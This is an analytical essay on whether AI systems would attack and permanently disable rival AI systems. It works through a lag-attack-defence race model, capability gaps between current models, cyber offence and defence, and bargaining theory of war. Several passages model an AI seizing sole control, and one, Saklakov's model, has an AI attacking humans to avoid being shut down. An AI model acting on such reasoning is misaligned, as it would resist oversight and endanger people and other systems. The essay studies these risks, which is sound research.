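The argument that an AI would want to eliminate a rival holds only if the AI keeps wanting more resources long after its ordinary needs are met, or expects the rival to take what it already has. It must also care little about what the rival would achieve, and expect to gain more from winning, after the damage of war, than from trading or sharing resources. Its other values must not weigh heavily against attacking, and it must think it can win without others then destroying it.

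A paperclip maximiser facing a rival that makes only pencils would meet most of these conditions, but a system with many values and modest needs would meet few. So the argument seems weak as a prediction about AI systems in general. It is stronger as a warning about groups of them, because a single aggressive system could be enough to start a war. If one system in twenty were aggressive and the peaceful ones couldn't tell which, they would have a reason to arm themselves.

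### Containing a rival or destroying it

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that a system would want its rival destroyed. The rival is dangerous because of what it can do, so it may be enough to limit its access to chips, take away its weapons or change its goals. The rival might agree to this. Omohundro expects that a defeated system would rather accept new goals that preserve part of its old ones than be destroyed. A contained rival could still be a trading partner, and a system that expects to survive defeat has less reason to fight to the end.

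Destroying a rival becomes more attractive when guarding it takes a lot of resources or a single escape would be disastrous. But an attacker that can't find every copy of its rival can't be sure it has contained or destroyed it, and any copy it misses will have good reason to fight back.

An open-ended maximiser might want a rival's computers for its own use even if the rival wasn't dangerous. It could take them without permanently deleting the rival, because storing an inactive copy of the rival's files would take almost no resources. The copy might be useful later, for instance as a source of knowledge or something to trade. Whether the maximiser kept the copy would depend largely on how likely it thought someone else was to find and run it.

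## Whether the first system could eliminate the others in time

An AI system that wants to disable its rivals has to do so before they can protect themselves. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, models this as a race against time. The model has few parts, so it is easy to see which assumptions produce its conclusions.

### The lag-attack-defence model

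Two developers are each building a powerful AI system, and one is ahead. Each system goes through a period the draft calls *takeoff*, which begins when the system comes into existence and ends when it is pursuing its goals on its own and could plan and carry out an attack or a defence. The *lag* is the time between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's. *Attack time* is how long the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack, and *defence time* is how long the follower needs after takeoff to protect itself. An attack permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't finished its defence and fails against one that has.

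Counting from the start of its own takeoff, the leader can strike after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower starts later, so it also has to make up the lag. The leader therefore wins if

takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time.

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

attack time < lag + defence time.

If both systems' takeoffs last equally long, a slow takeoff gives the follower no extra time, because it delays the leader's attack by as much as the follower's defence. If the follower's takeoff lasts a month longer, perhaps because its developer is more careful, the follower is in effect another month behind.

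A defence can be quicker than an attack and still come too late. If an attack takes six days and a defence takes three, a system more than three days behind the first will lose.

The lag also matters more as the systems become faster. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example with an attack time of 100, a defence time of 50 and a lag of 51. The leader narrowly wins, because its attack takes 100 and the follower needs 101 (the lag plus the defence time) to be safe. If a shortage of computers makes attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 and the follower is safe after 126. A tenfold increase in speed would cut attack and defence times to a tenth, but it wouldn't shorten a lag that depends on when human developers started their projects.

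### Two worked cases

The draft works out two cases without giving a unit of time, so this report uses days. In the first case, the lag averages 60 days, attack time 6 and defence time 3. The leader is almost certain to win, because 6 days is far less than the lag and defence time combined, which is 63. In the second case, the lag averages 15 days, attack time 30 and defence time 3. The leader would have to attack within about 18 days but usually needs about 30, so its chance of winning is about 0.003.

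To get these probabilities, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat each duration as a normally distributed quantity, one that follows a bell curve. In the second case the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3 for the lag, 3 for attack time and 1 for defence time. The leader wins if

*D* = lag + defence time − attack time

is above zero. The average of *D* is 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three durations are independent, the standard deviation of *D* is √(3² + 3² + 1²) = √19, or about 4.36. For the leader to win, *D* has to come out 12/4.36, or about 2.75, standard deviations above its average. That happens about 0.3% of the time. In the first case *D* averages 57 with a standard deviation of about 3.3, so the leader loses only if *D* falls 17 standard deviations below its average.

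Such small standard deviations imply that we know these durations to within a few days, which nobody does. With more uncertainty, a follower that looks safe on average may be in considerable danger. If we keep the averages of the second case but raise the standard deviation of the lag to 10 days and that of the attack time to 15, the leader's chance of eliminating the follower in time rises from 0.003 to about 0.25.

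The draft also has a rougher method, which only requires guessing which duration is longest. The leader always wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time. In the draft's example, someone expects the lag to last months, attack and defence to take days, and defence to take about half as long as attack.

| Longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
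| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence together exceed attack |

The four certain victories add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, since the leader might also win in the last two cases.

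### The decision to attack

In the simplest form of the model, the leader attacks as soon as it can. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it choose whether to attack. The chance of victory it needs is the same as before, (*C* − *L*) / (*W* − *L*), where *W* is the value of winning, *L* the value of losing and *C* the value of leaving the rival alone. If *W* is 100, *L* is 20 and *C* is 60, the threshold is 40/80, or 0.5. If losing is no worse than leaving the rival alone, *L* is also 60, so the threshold is zero and any chance of victory justifies an attack.

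The draft concludes that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The penalty needed to deter them depends on the odds. A leader with a 0.92 chance of victory holds back only if the loss from failure is at least 11.5 times the gain from victory (0.92/0.08). With the values above, victory is worth 40 points, so the loss would have to be at least 460. A leader in the second worked case has only a 0.003 chance of victory, so a loss of a single point would be enough.

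Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention sanctions and retaliation as possible costs of failure, but they expect a failed attack to leave the leader only slightly worse off than peace would. This seems too optimistic. A failed attack leaves behind a rival that now knows it has an enemy, and the leader's own sponsor may shut the leader down. The prediction that leaders nearly always attack is therefore most plausible when the rival is so far behind that an attack is unlikely to fail, and weak in a close race.

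The follower might also attack, but it starts later than the leader. If the leader defends itself, the follower's attack succeeds only if lag + attack time < defence time. A follower that prepares an attack instead of a defence also leaves itself open to attack by the leader. For both reasons, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the follower to defend itself.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

Developers keep much of their work secret, so a system may not know whether it is the leader. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be 60 days ahead of its rival or 60 days behind. With the attack and defence times of the first case, its attack succeeds if it is ahead but fails if it is behind and the rival defends itself. Its chance of victory falls from almost 1 to 0.5, the threshold in the example above, so it would hold back if it were any less confident that it was ahead.

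Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's second reason why uncertainty favours defence is that a system that may be behind may also be attacked. This reason works only if a defence could be ready in time, so uncertainty favours peace most when the race is close. A system that is 60 days behind can't protect itself from an attack that takes 6 days. If it expects to be attacked, it loses nothing by preparing its own attack in case it turns out to be ahead. In the second worked case, the follower's defence is ready after 18 days and the leader's attack after 30, so defending makes sense even for a system that fears it is behind.

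### More than one rival

To gain sole control, a leader has to defeat every rival. If it has a 0.92 chance against each and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating them all is about 0.66 (0.92⁵) with five rivals and about 0.43 (0.92¹⁰) with ten. If it attacks only when that chance is at least 0.5, it will attack five rivals but not ten. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a leader with more targets has to divide its resources among them, so each attack takes longer.

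The outcomes probably wouldn't be independent, though. If ten rival systems all run the same operating system, one flaw might let the leader into all of them. If the attacks all succeed or all fail together, the leader's chance of defeating every rival stays at 0.92 however many there are. Rivals that are further behind are also easier to defeat, so the second and third systems may matter more than the other eight. Additional rivals reduce the leader's chance most if they use different software and are all close behind it.

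### What the model leaves out

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the two systems in their model can't make a deal, arguing that a leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway. They also recommend keeping AI systems ignorant of each other's abilities, so that a leader is less sure of winning. This might backfire if a deal were possible because, as they acknowledge in a footnote to the draft, rivals that can bargain may need to know each other's strength to agree on terms. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein later applied a bargaining model to conflict between AI and humanity, and argued that such bargaining would be especially likely to fail.

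The model also makes victory depend entirely on timing. In the model, a defence that is ready one minute before the attack works perfectly and for ever, however much stronger the attacker is. In a real contest, a leader whose attack fails may find another weakness a few months later.

The draft mentions an alternative from the economics of conflict, in which relative strength determines the odds. If the leader spends *C*₁ on the fight and the follower spends *C*₂, with both amounts measured in computing power, the leader's chance of winning could be

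*C*₁ᵐ / (*C*₁ᵐ + *C*₂ᵐ),

where *m* sets how much an advantage counts. A leader with twice the computing power wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and about 97% of the time if *m* is 5.

Once strength matters, the course of the takeoff matters too. The draft cites an example from Bostrom in which a system takes nine months to get from human-level ability to the point where its own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. When a project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence, its rival is still three months away from driving most of its own improvement. The lag stays at six months, but the difference in strength grows enormously during the leader's last three months.

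### How far apart today's leading models are

Measurements of today's models give a rough idea of how long the lag might be. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

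In the lag-attack-defence model, if a follower is seven weeks behind and needs three days to defend itself, the leader wins with any attack that takes less than 52 days. The follower could therefore be defenceless even when customers see little difference between the two systems. The real lag might be longer or shorter than seven weeks. The median is for each model rather than each company, so it may include cases where a developer overtook its own earlier model. The index covers models that outsiders can test, and a developer may have a stronger one that it hasn't released.

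Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, show how far behind a larger group of possible rivals might be. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Points don't convert neatly into months. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months rather than four.

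Skill at breaking into computers may be a better guide to a war than general ability. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about four months behind closed models on narrow hacking tasks and about seven months behind on longer operations. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months. CAISI, the equivalent body in the United States, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was still six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A war would probably be more like the longer operations, so the larger figures seem more relevant.

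### Why a better score is not a better army

The ranking can depend on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. Finding a flaw is useful to attackers and defenders, but an attacker also has to exploit it. Epoch AI's overall index is less sensitive to any single test, though it can score a model on as few as four tests.

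Even a perfect test of ability would leave out much of what decides a war. A slightly weaker model running on ten times as many chips could search for flaws in far more places at once. A system already inside its rival's network needs less skill than one that still has to break in. Backups, guards and control over electricity also matter. The chance of victory can't be calculated from an 8-point difference in scores alone, because that difference might mean almost nothing against a well-protected rival or might be enough to find a flaw that the rival missed.

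### How long an attack would take

A cyberattack can reach its target almost instantly, but planning one probably takes longer. The attacker has to find a way in, learn how the rival's systems work, and reach enough of them to do lasting damage. Wu points out that a leader that has hacked into its rival still needs time to gain full control, and that the rival may find ways to resist in the meantime.

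Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think cyber conflict favours the attacker when both sides invest little, and may favour the defender when both invest a lot. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, there is a 99% chance that the defender has fixed a different flaw from the one the attacker found. More effort may not help the defender until it is nearly finished. If each side finds 99 of the 100, the attacker still has a 99% chance of knowing the one the defender missed, and the defender is safe only once it has found them all.

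The defender's position is usually better than this example suggests, because one flaw is seldom enough for an attack to succeed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that defenders design their own networks and can monitor them, while an attacker needs time to get through every layer of protection. A system could also disconnect its most important computers to protect them from attack, though this would make them less useful.

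Defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens on them, while an attacker has to get through every layer of protection, which takes time. A system at risk of attack could also disconnect its most important computers, though this would make them less useful.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Twenty-one large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Organisations usually disclose flaws in order to fix them, so much of this increase probably helps defenders. Mozilla used the same model to look for flaws in its Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the rapid progress to both better models and better ways of directing them. Mozilla's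 *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders, who had previously fought attackers to a draw, can now win "decisively".

But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from 8 of them without human help. Even a model that is months behind can do this. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defence time therefore has to include the time it takes to install a fix. This delay may matter less to an advanced AI system, which could repair its own computers at once without publishing anything.

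A weaker system can also be useful in defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic in the same article replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points fit the model, in which the follower must be ready in time but doesn't have to match the leader's strength. None of these cases involved an attempt to destroy a rival AI system permanently, so they are weak evidence of how long that would take.

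### Whether AI-run research could widen the gap

The leading developer could use its AI system to speed up its own research. Suppose it had a four-month lead and its progress became five times as fast. By the time its rival reached the level at which the speed-up began, the leader would have made as much progress as it used to make in 20 months. On Epoch AI's index, that would be about 23 points instead of about 5. The rival would then speed up too, so it could stay four months behind even though the gap in ability had grown about fivefold.

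Several things could limit the leader's advantage. Wu suggests that progress may bring diminishing returns, so the leader slows down and the others catch up. Rivals may also copy the leader's methods, although Wu notes that even a project that watches the leader closely needs time to switch to a better approach. The leader may also need new chip factories or power stations for its next model, and faster research doesn't build those.

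In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge makes a broader case that no system will pull decisively ahead. He uses "monotheism" for a future with a singleton and "polytheism" for one in which many AI systems of roughly similar power coexist. He argues that a singleton is likely only if the leader can double its abilities in much less time than its rivals need to catch up. With a four-month lead, a system that doubles its abilities every three months ends up about 2.5 times as capable as a rival on the same path. A system that doubles them every month ends up 16 times as capable, and one that doubles them every week ends up more than 100,000 times as capable.

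Millidge expects the slower end of this range. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, which leaves little time for repeated improvement during a close race. Current models produce at most a few thousand *tokens*, or fragments of words, a second, while earlier writers imagined an AI that could think at the speed of a computer chip, with billions of steps a second. Improvements also tend to need more and more computing power. He allows that a system might learn new skills without full retraining, which would make the cycle much faster.

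Even a much more capable system would have to use its ability to gain control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks that winning political power or buying up the world's computers would take too long, which leaves cyberattack as the most obvious route. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage against cyberattacks, but suspects that a fully developed superintelligence would be very good at hacking.

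If no early attack succeeds, a small lead might still grow, because a larger AI system has more resources to invest. Millidge takes this possibility seriously, since AI systems might avoid the internal quarrels that slow down large human organisations. But he argues that the others would combine against the leader, as players of strategy games do when one of them gets too strong. If strengths add up, three equal followers could outmatch a leader 2.5 times as strong as each of them, but it would take 17 followers to outmatch a leader 16 times as strong.

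The best reply to Millidge comes from the lag-attack-defence model. A leader can win without being many times as capable as its rivals if it disables them before they are ready. Even with a lead of only four months and slow improvement throughout, it might win with an attack that takes two weeks. Forming a coalition would not help the rivals, because a surprise attack gives them no time to notice the danger, build trust and agree on a plan. Millidge himself notes that alliances form more easily in games, where players can talk instantly and care mostly about winning.

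*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) adds that superintelligence could speed up all later military research, so the only state that had it might overwhelm all others. Yet it also predicts that some of the resulting weapons would give great advantages but leave an enemy able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The leading state could then defeat a rival AI system and still be destroyed by the rival's sponsor.

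The dispute is largely about whether a fast attack could also be permanent. Shutting down a rival's data centres might take days. Keeping them shut would be harder, because the sponsor may have offline copies of the system, spare computers and people who can rebuild it. If the leader had to find every copy and also hold off a hostile state, the attack could take months or years, giving Millidge's coalition time to form. If the sponsor kept everything in a few connected data centres, a lead of seven weeks might be enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that eliminating a rival state's AI programme would be feasible, but warns that leaders in a crisis could overestimate their chances, especially if they had to act quickly on large amounts of AI-generated data. They could then start a war by launching an attack that was unlikely to succeed.

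## Why rational systems might fight although war is costly

A system that would probably win a war may still do better by making a deal, because fighting uses up part of what the two sides could divide. If both sides could foresee how a war would end, they could agree on that outcome at once and keep everything the fighting would have destroyed. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is that it recurs despite its costs, and asks what stops rational opponents from reaching such a deal.

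Some leaders start wars irrationally, and others do so because they enjoy the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. Fearon sets both cases aside. An AI system that cared nothing about people would resemble the second kind of leader, because it wouldn't count human deaths as losses. But it would still lose machines and energy, so it would have a reason to prefer a deal.

### The bargaining range

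Suppose that A and B are competing for a prize worth 100, such as the output of a group of data centres. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to war, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A with less than 70. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 50 and 70 to fighting, and these divisions make up the *bargaining range*.

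More generally, if the prize is worth 1, A's chance of victory is *p*, and war would cost A and B *a* and *b*, both sides do better with a deal that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is the total cost of the war, so a less costly war leaves less room for a deal. If A had a 60% chance of victory and fighting cost each side only 1% of the prize, A's share would have to be between 59% and 61%.

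Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what a side could gain by winning. If two AI systems were fighting over a galaxy, the loss of every data centre on Earth might be tiny compared with the prize. There would still be deals that both sides preferred to war, but the range of such deals would be so narrow that a small misjudgement could prevent agreement.

The result also assumes that neither side likes to gamble. Suppose A needs at least 90 of the 100 units to achieve its goal, and anything less is worthless to it. A has a 60% chance of getting them through war, while B would concede at most 70, so A fights. Fearon compares leaders who like such gambles to compulsive gamblers and thinks there have been few of them, possibly including Hitler. It's less clear that such gamblers would be rare among AI systems, whose goals could be much stranger.

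Both sides prefer any deal within the bargaining range to war, so two popular explanations of war are inadequate. The first is that a side fights when it expects to gain more than it loses. If A started with nothing, it would expect to gain 50 by fighting, but both sides would prefer a deal in which B gave it 55. The second is that no court or police force stands above the two sides. This makes war possible, but it doesn't explain why they would choose war over a deal that both prefer.

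### What could prevent a deal

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* extends Fearon's theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human abilities. The table lists the ways Clifton thinks systems that maximise expected value could end up in *costly conflict*, which leaves them all worse off than some agreement they could have reached.

| What prevents a deal | Example |
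|---|---|
| One side has private information that it can't or won't disclose | A hides its strength, so B offers too little |
| The two sides can't bind themselves to a settlement | B promises A a fair share later but will be able to break the promise |
| The prize is indivisible and they can't draw lots for it | Only one of two claimants can hold a throne |
| They settle into a bad arrangement although a better one is available | Each prepares for war because it expects the other to |
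| They both hope for a deal but make choices that clash | Each commits itself in advance to a demand that the other has ruled out |
| One side expects punishment for cooperating | A refuses all deals because it thinks B treats those who offer them worst |

Clifton argues, without a formal proof, that this list is complete. It is longer than Fearon's because Fearon assumes that two sides will find a good arrangement if there is one that both would keep to. Clifton doesn't assume this, but thinks systems are unlikely to settle into a bad arrangement when a better one is available, and finds it implausible that they would expect to be punished for cooperating.

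### Disagreement about who would win

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. If A puts its chance of victory at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A won't accept less than 50 and B won't accept less than 60. These demands add up to 110, which is more than the prize, so no division satisfies both. A smaller disagreement would leave room for a deal. If B put its chance at 0.55, it would accept 45, and the demands would add up to 95.

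Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, argues that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds of winning. If A and B disagree, each must therefore know something that the other doesn't, such as a secret weapon or plan. But each also knows that its rival has secrets, so it should distrust its own estimate. If they shared what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could find a deal. So ignorance can't explain a war unless something also prevents them from sharing information.

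Fearon argues that rational rivals may fight a costly war because each side can gain by deceiving the other. A weak side may get a better deal by pretending to be strong, and a strong side may hide its strength because an enemy that knew its plans could counter them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance if it attacked immediately, so the two estimates added up to almost 150%. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew much more than Russia did about how the untested Japanese army would fight.

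Announcing one's strength or determination doesn't help convince a rival, because a bluffer would say the same. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning changed few minds in Berlin. A signal that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising an army, is more convincing. But Fearon points out that such signals are often convincing because they create a real risk of war.

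Two sides can also agree on the odds and still fight, if one doesn't know how costly the other would find a war. Suppose both sides put A's chance of victory at 0.6, but A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 2. B would concede up to 70 if its cost is 10, but only up to 62 if it is 2. A can demand 62 and be sure of peace, or demand 70 and risk a war, which would be worth 50 to A. If A thinks there is an 80% chance that B's cost is 10, demanding 70 is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66 on average, which is more than 62, so A does better by accepting a 20% risk of war.

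Goldstein argues that in a war between AI and humanity, the two sides would be unusually likely to disagree about their relative strength. Many of his reasons apply equally to a war between two AI systems. Test scores don't show how likely a system is to win, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. The fighting might be over information or parts of the internet, not territory. Even a system's developers can't predict exactly how it will pursue its goals or how it will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

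Other reasons for disagreeing about strength apply mainly to a war with humans. Goldstein mentions that weapons designed for human bodies may not work on machines, that people and AI make decisions at different speeds, and that people tend to underestimate AI. He also expects people and AI to analyse evidence differently, whereas two AI systems that had learned from similar data might reason similarly. Two AI systems therefore seem more likely to disagree about strength than states that have fought before, but less likely than AI and humanity.

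### Whether superintelligent rivals would know who would win

A common objection in online discussions is that superintelligent rivals would know who would win, so the weaker would give way without a fight. To reach a deal, they would need only to agree on the odds, not to be certain of the result. Even a system that was sure to win would have a reason to settle. In the example, certain victory would be worth 90 after the costs of war, so the stronger side would do better to accept an offer of 95.

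Another argument is that rivals would reveal their strength voluntarily if they could prove it. Clifton calls this "unraveling". Suppose strength runs from 1 to 10 and everyone assumes a silent system is average, at 5.5. Every system stronger than that gains by proving its strength. The silent systems then range from 1 to 5 and average 3, so those at 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. This continues until only the weakest system is left, with nothing to gain by proving its strength. AI systems might be able to provide such proof by letting rivals inspect their code, which human governments can't do with their leaders' minds.

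Intelligence doesn't give a system access to what its rival has hidden. A system also may not want to prove its strength, because the proof may destroy its advantage. If system A has found a flaw in system B's software, it can't show B the flaw without giving B a chance to repair it. This would be a serious problem in cyber conflict, where much of a system's strength may consist of such secrets.

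Clifton gives three further reasons why capable systems might not overcome secrecy. A system in a close race might fall behind if it took the time to make itself, or a successor, more transparent. Early systems might be able to start destructive wars before they could inspect one another reliably. For very complex systems, such as whole AI civilisations, the only way to learn how willing they were to fight might be to simulate what they would do, which would take a lot of resources.

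These replies don't show that superintelligent rivals would often misjudge each other, and such rivals might well do so less often than human governments. But the objection also assumes that knowing the odds is enough to prevent a war, which is false when the odds are about to change.

### When power is shifting

Suppose A and B are fighting over something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If A's chance of victory is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.3 next year, war next year will be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to A and 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to B. B will then refuse any deal that gives A more than 40. Fighting today is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A, so A attacks now, even if both sides know all the odds.

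B would promise A 55 next year, because war today is worth only 30 to B. But once B is stronger, it will do better by fighting than by giving A 55, so A has no reason to believe the promise. This is a *commitment problem*, a failure to agree because one side can't trust the other to keep the deal later.

The example assumes B can't compensate A today. If B could hand over something worth 35 that A could keep, A would end up with 55 even if it got only 20 next year. B would have 45, which is also better than war. Fearon notes that a rising power has good reason to offer such concessions, since it doesn't want to fight while it is still weak. In his view, its growth leads to war only because the rising power can't make a binding promise and can't hand over enough in advance to make up for this.

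Advance payment might be difficult between AI systems. A new system may own very little, and its chips would be valuable to a rival partly because they would make the rival stronger. Goldstein describes similar bargains between humans and AI. Letting an AI improve itself shifts power towards the AI, and a working off-switch shifts power towards humans. He compares both to the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured in 1967, because holding it gave either side a military advantage.

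Goldstein expects AI to gain power over humanity quickly, because developers keep using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI may help improve itself. He cites later work by Fearon to suggest that rational opponents may still be able to bargain reliably when power shifts gradually, but that sudden jumps are more dangerous. A fast shift also leaves the declining side less time to find allies or negotiate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to rival states and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state builds superintelligence.

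Only relative growth matters between two AI systems, so if both double their strength in the same year, the odds of either winning a war may not change. The lead among today's models has changed many times since early 2024, and a system about to lose the lead has less reason to attack if it expects to regain it within months. It has more reason to attack if it expects its rival to pull ahead permanently, perhaps because the rival is about to automate its own research.

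Shifts in power may be the most serious of these causes for AI systems, because they could be unusually fast and better information doesn't prevent them. Better information could even trigger a war if a system discovered that its rival was about to overtake it.

### Striking first and the security dilemma

A commitment problem also arises when surprise is a large advantage. If whichever side strikes first wins with probability 0.7, each expects 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 from a surprise attack, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Each could promise not to attack, but neither could rely on the other's promise. If the probability were 0.55, each would expect only 45, and an equal split would keep the peace. The advantage could be large between AI systems that had no safe backups, because a cyberattack can arrive without warning.

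In a *security dilemma*, one side's efforts to protect itself can alarm the other by making it less safe, although neither may want a war. AI systems could easily get into this situation, because much of what they did for protection would also help them attack. For example, a system that searches common software for flaws to repair its own copy also learns how to break into any rival that uses the same software.

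Fearon doesn't think the security dilemma is enough to explain a war. If side A foresees that its preparations will provoke side B to attack, it could offer B a deal instead. Otherwise, the war results from a miscalculation, and we still need to explain why the two sides couldn't clear it up by talking.

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes two reasons for not cooperating: greed, when a side can do better by exploiting a partner that cooperates, and fear that the partner won't cooperate. Goldstein gives an example that involves only fear. Two sides at war each decide whether to limit the fighting. Each gets 0.4 if both do, and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Neither side gains by fighting without limit against an opponent that holds back, but holding back is the better choice only if the opponent is more than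 50% likely to do the same.

Fearon cites two opposing views on whether this kind of fear can reinforce itself. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that such a spiral could drive rational opponents to attack, while the political scientist Robert Powell argued that no such spiral exists between them.

Restraint is easier when both sides recognise the same limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein expects few such limits in a war between AI and humanity, partly because AI may have no civilians or cities that people could agree to spare. Two AI systems would have more in common. Both would probably have data centres, backups and power supplies, which each could spare on the other's side. But they would have no precedents for judging which limits to expect.

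Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, offers a mathematical model of a similar problem. Like Goldstein's paper, it concerns humans against AI. A single AI earns a reward of 1 in each period until humans shut it down, which happens with probability *s* per period. It values a reward in the next period at γ times the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares a lot about the future. If it never attacks, its expected reward is

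1 / (1 − γ(1 − *s*)).

If it attacks at once, it pays a cost *K* but is safe from then on, which is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − *K*.

With γ at 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per period, peace is worth about 50 and an attack is worth 99 minus its cost, *K*. The AI therefore attacks if *K* is less than about 49. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it attacks only if *K* is less than about 3.7. Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI would lose nothing by attacking. Humans who understood its incentives would try to shut it down first, and the AI would expect them to.

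This conclusion depends on two strong assumptions, that an attack always succeeds and that the two sides can't make a deal. If humans could credibly reduce the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1%, peace would be worth about 91 to the AI, and it would attack only if attacking cost less than about 8. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would gain nothing by attacking, even at no cost. The model therefore illustrates a commitment problem, because a promise not to shut the AI down could prevent the war only if the AI could believe it.

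Two AI systems could be in a similar position, each with the power to destroy the other. Saklakov conjectures, but doesn't prove, that in such cases one system with nothing to lose by seizing power could start a conflict that draws in the rest.

### Indivisible prizes

Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem to rule out compromise. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, because one side can usually pay the other, or the two sides can take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

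For AI systems, sole control of the world might be an indivisible prize. A lottery that gave A a 60% chance of winning it and B a 40% chance would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. But if B lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result, while war would still be worth 30 to it, so it would fight. Powell (2006) argues that we should treat indivisible prizes as commitment problems rather than as a separate cause of war. Indivisible prizes may matter less to AI systems than to people, since energy, matter and computing time are easy to divide.

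### Commitments that clash

Systems that could make binding promises would avoid many of these wars by committing to peaceful settlements. But this ability also creates a new danger, because a system could commit itself to a demand and to war if its rival refuses.

In the original example, A might commit to accepting no less than 65, and B no less than 45. Each demand is reasonable, since the other side would rather meet it than fight. But the demands add up to 110, so the two go to war.

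Each side may have had a good reason to commit itself. If neither had committed, they might have settled on 60 for A and 40 for B. If only A commits, B gives way and A gets 65, a gain of 5. If B has also committed, they fight a war worth 50 to A, which is 5 less than A would have got by giving way. A should therefore commit if it thinks the chance that B has committed is below 50%, and the same calculation holds for B. If each thinks the other probably hasn't committed, both commit and they fight.

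This danger may be greater between AI systems than between people. A human leader who has made a rash threat can usually find an excuse to back down, but an AI system might change its own code to make backing down impossible. It might also hurry to commit itself, because its rival may commit first if it waits to learn more about that rival.

Clifton points out that honesty and the ability to make binding promises don't solve this problem, because systems sometimes have to commit themselves before they know what others have done. More credible commitments could make matters worse by encouraging systems to threaten each other more often. A fallback rule for settling incompatible demands might help, but only if both sides had adopted one in time.

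### When war isn't costly to one side

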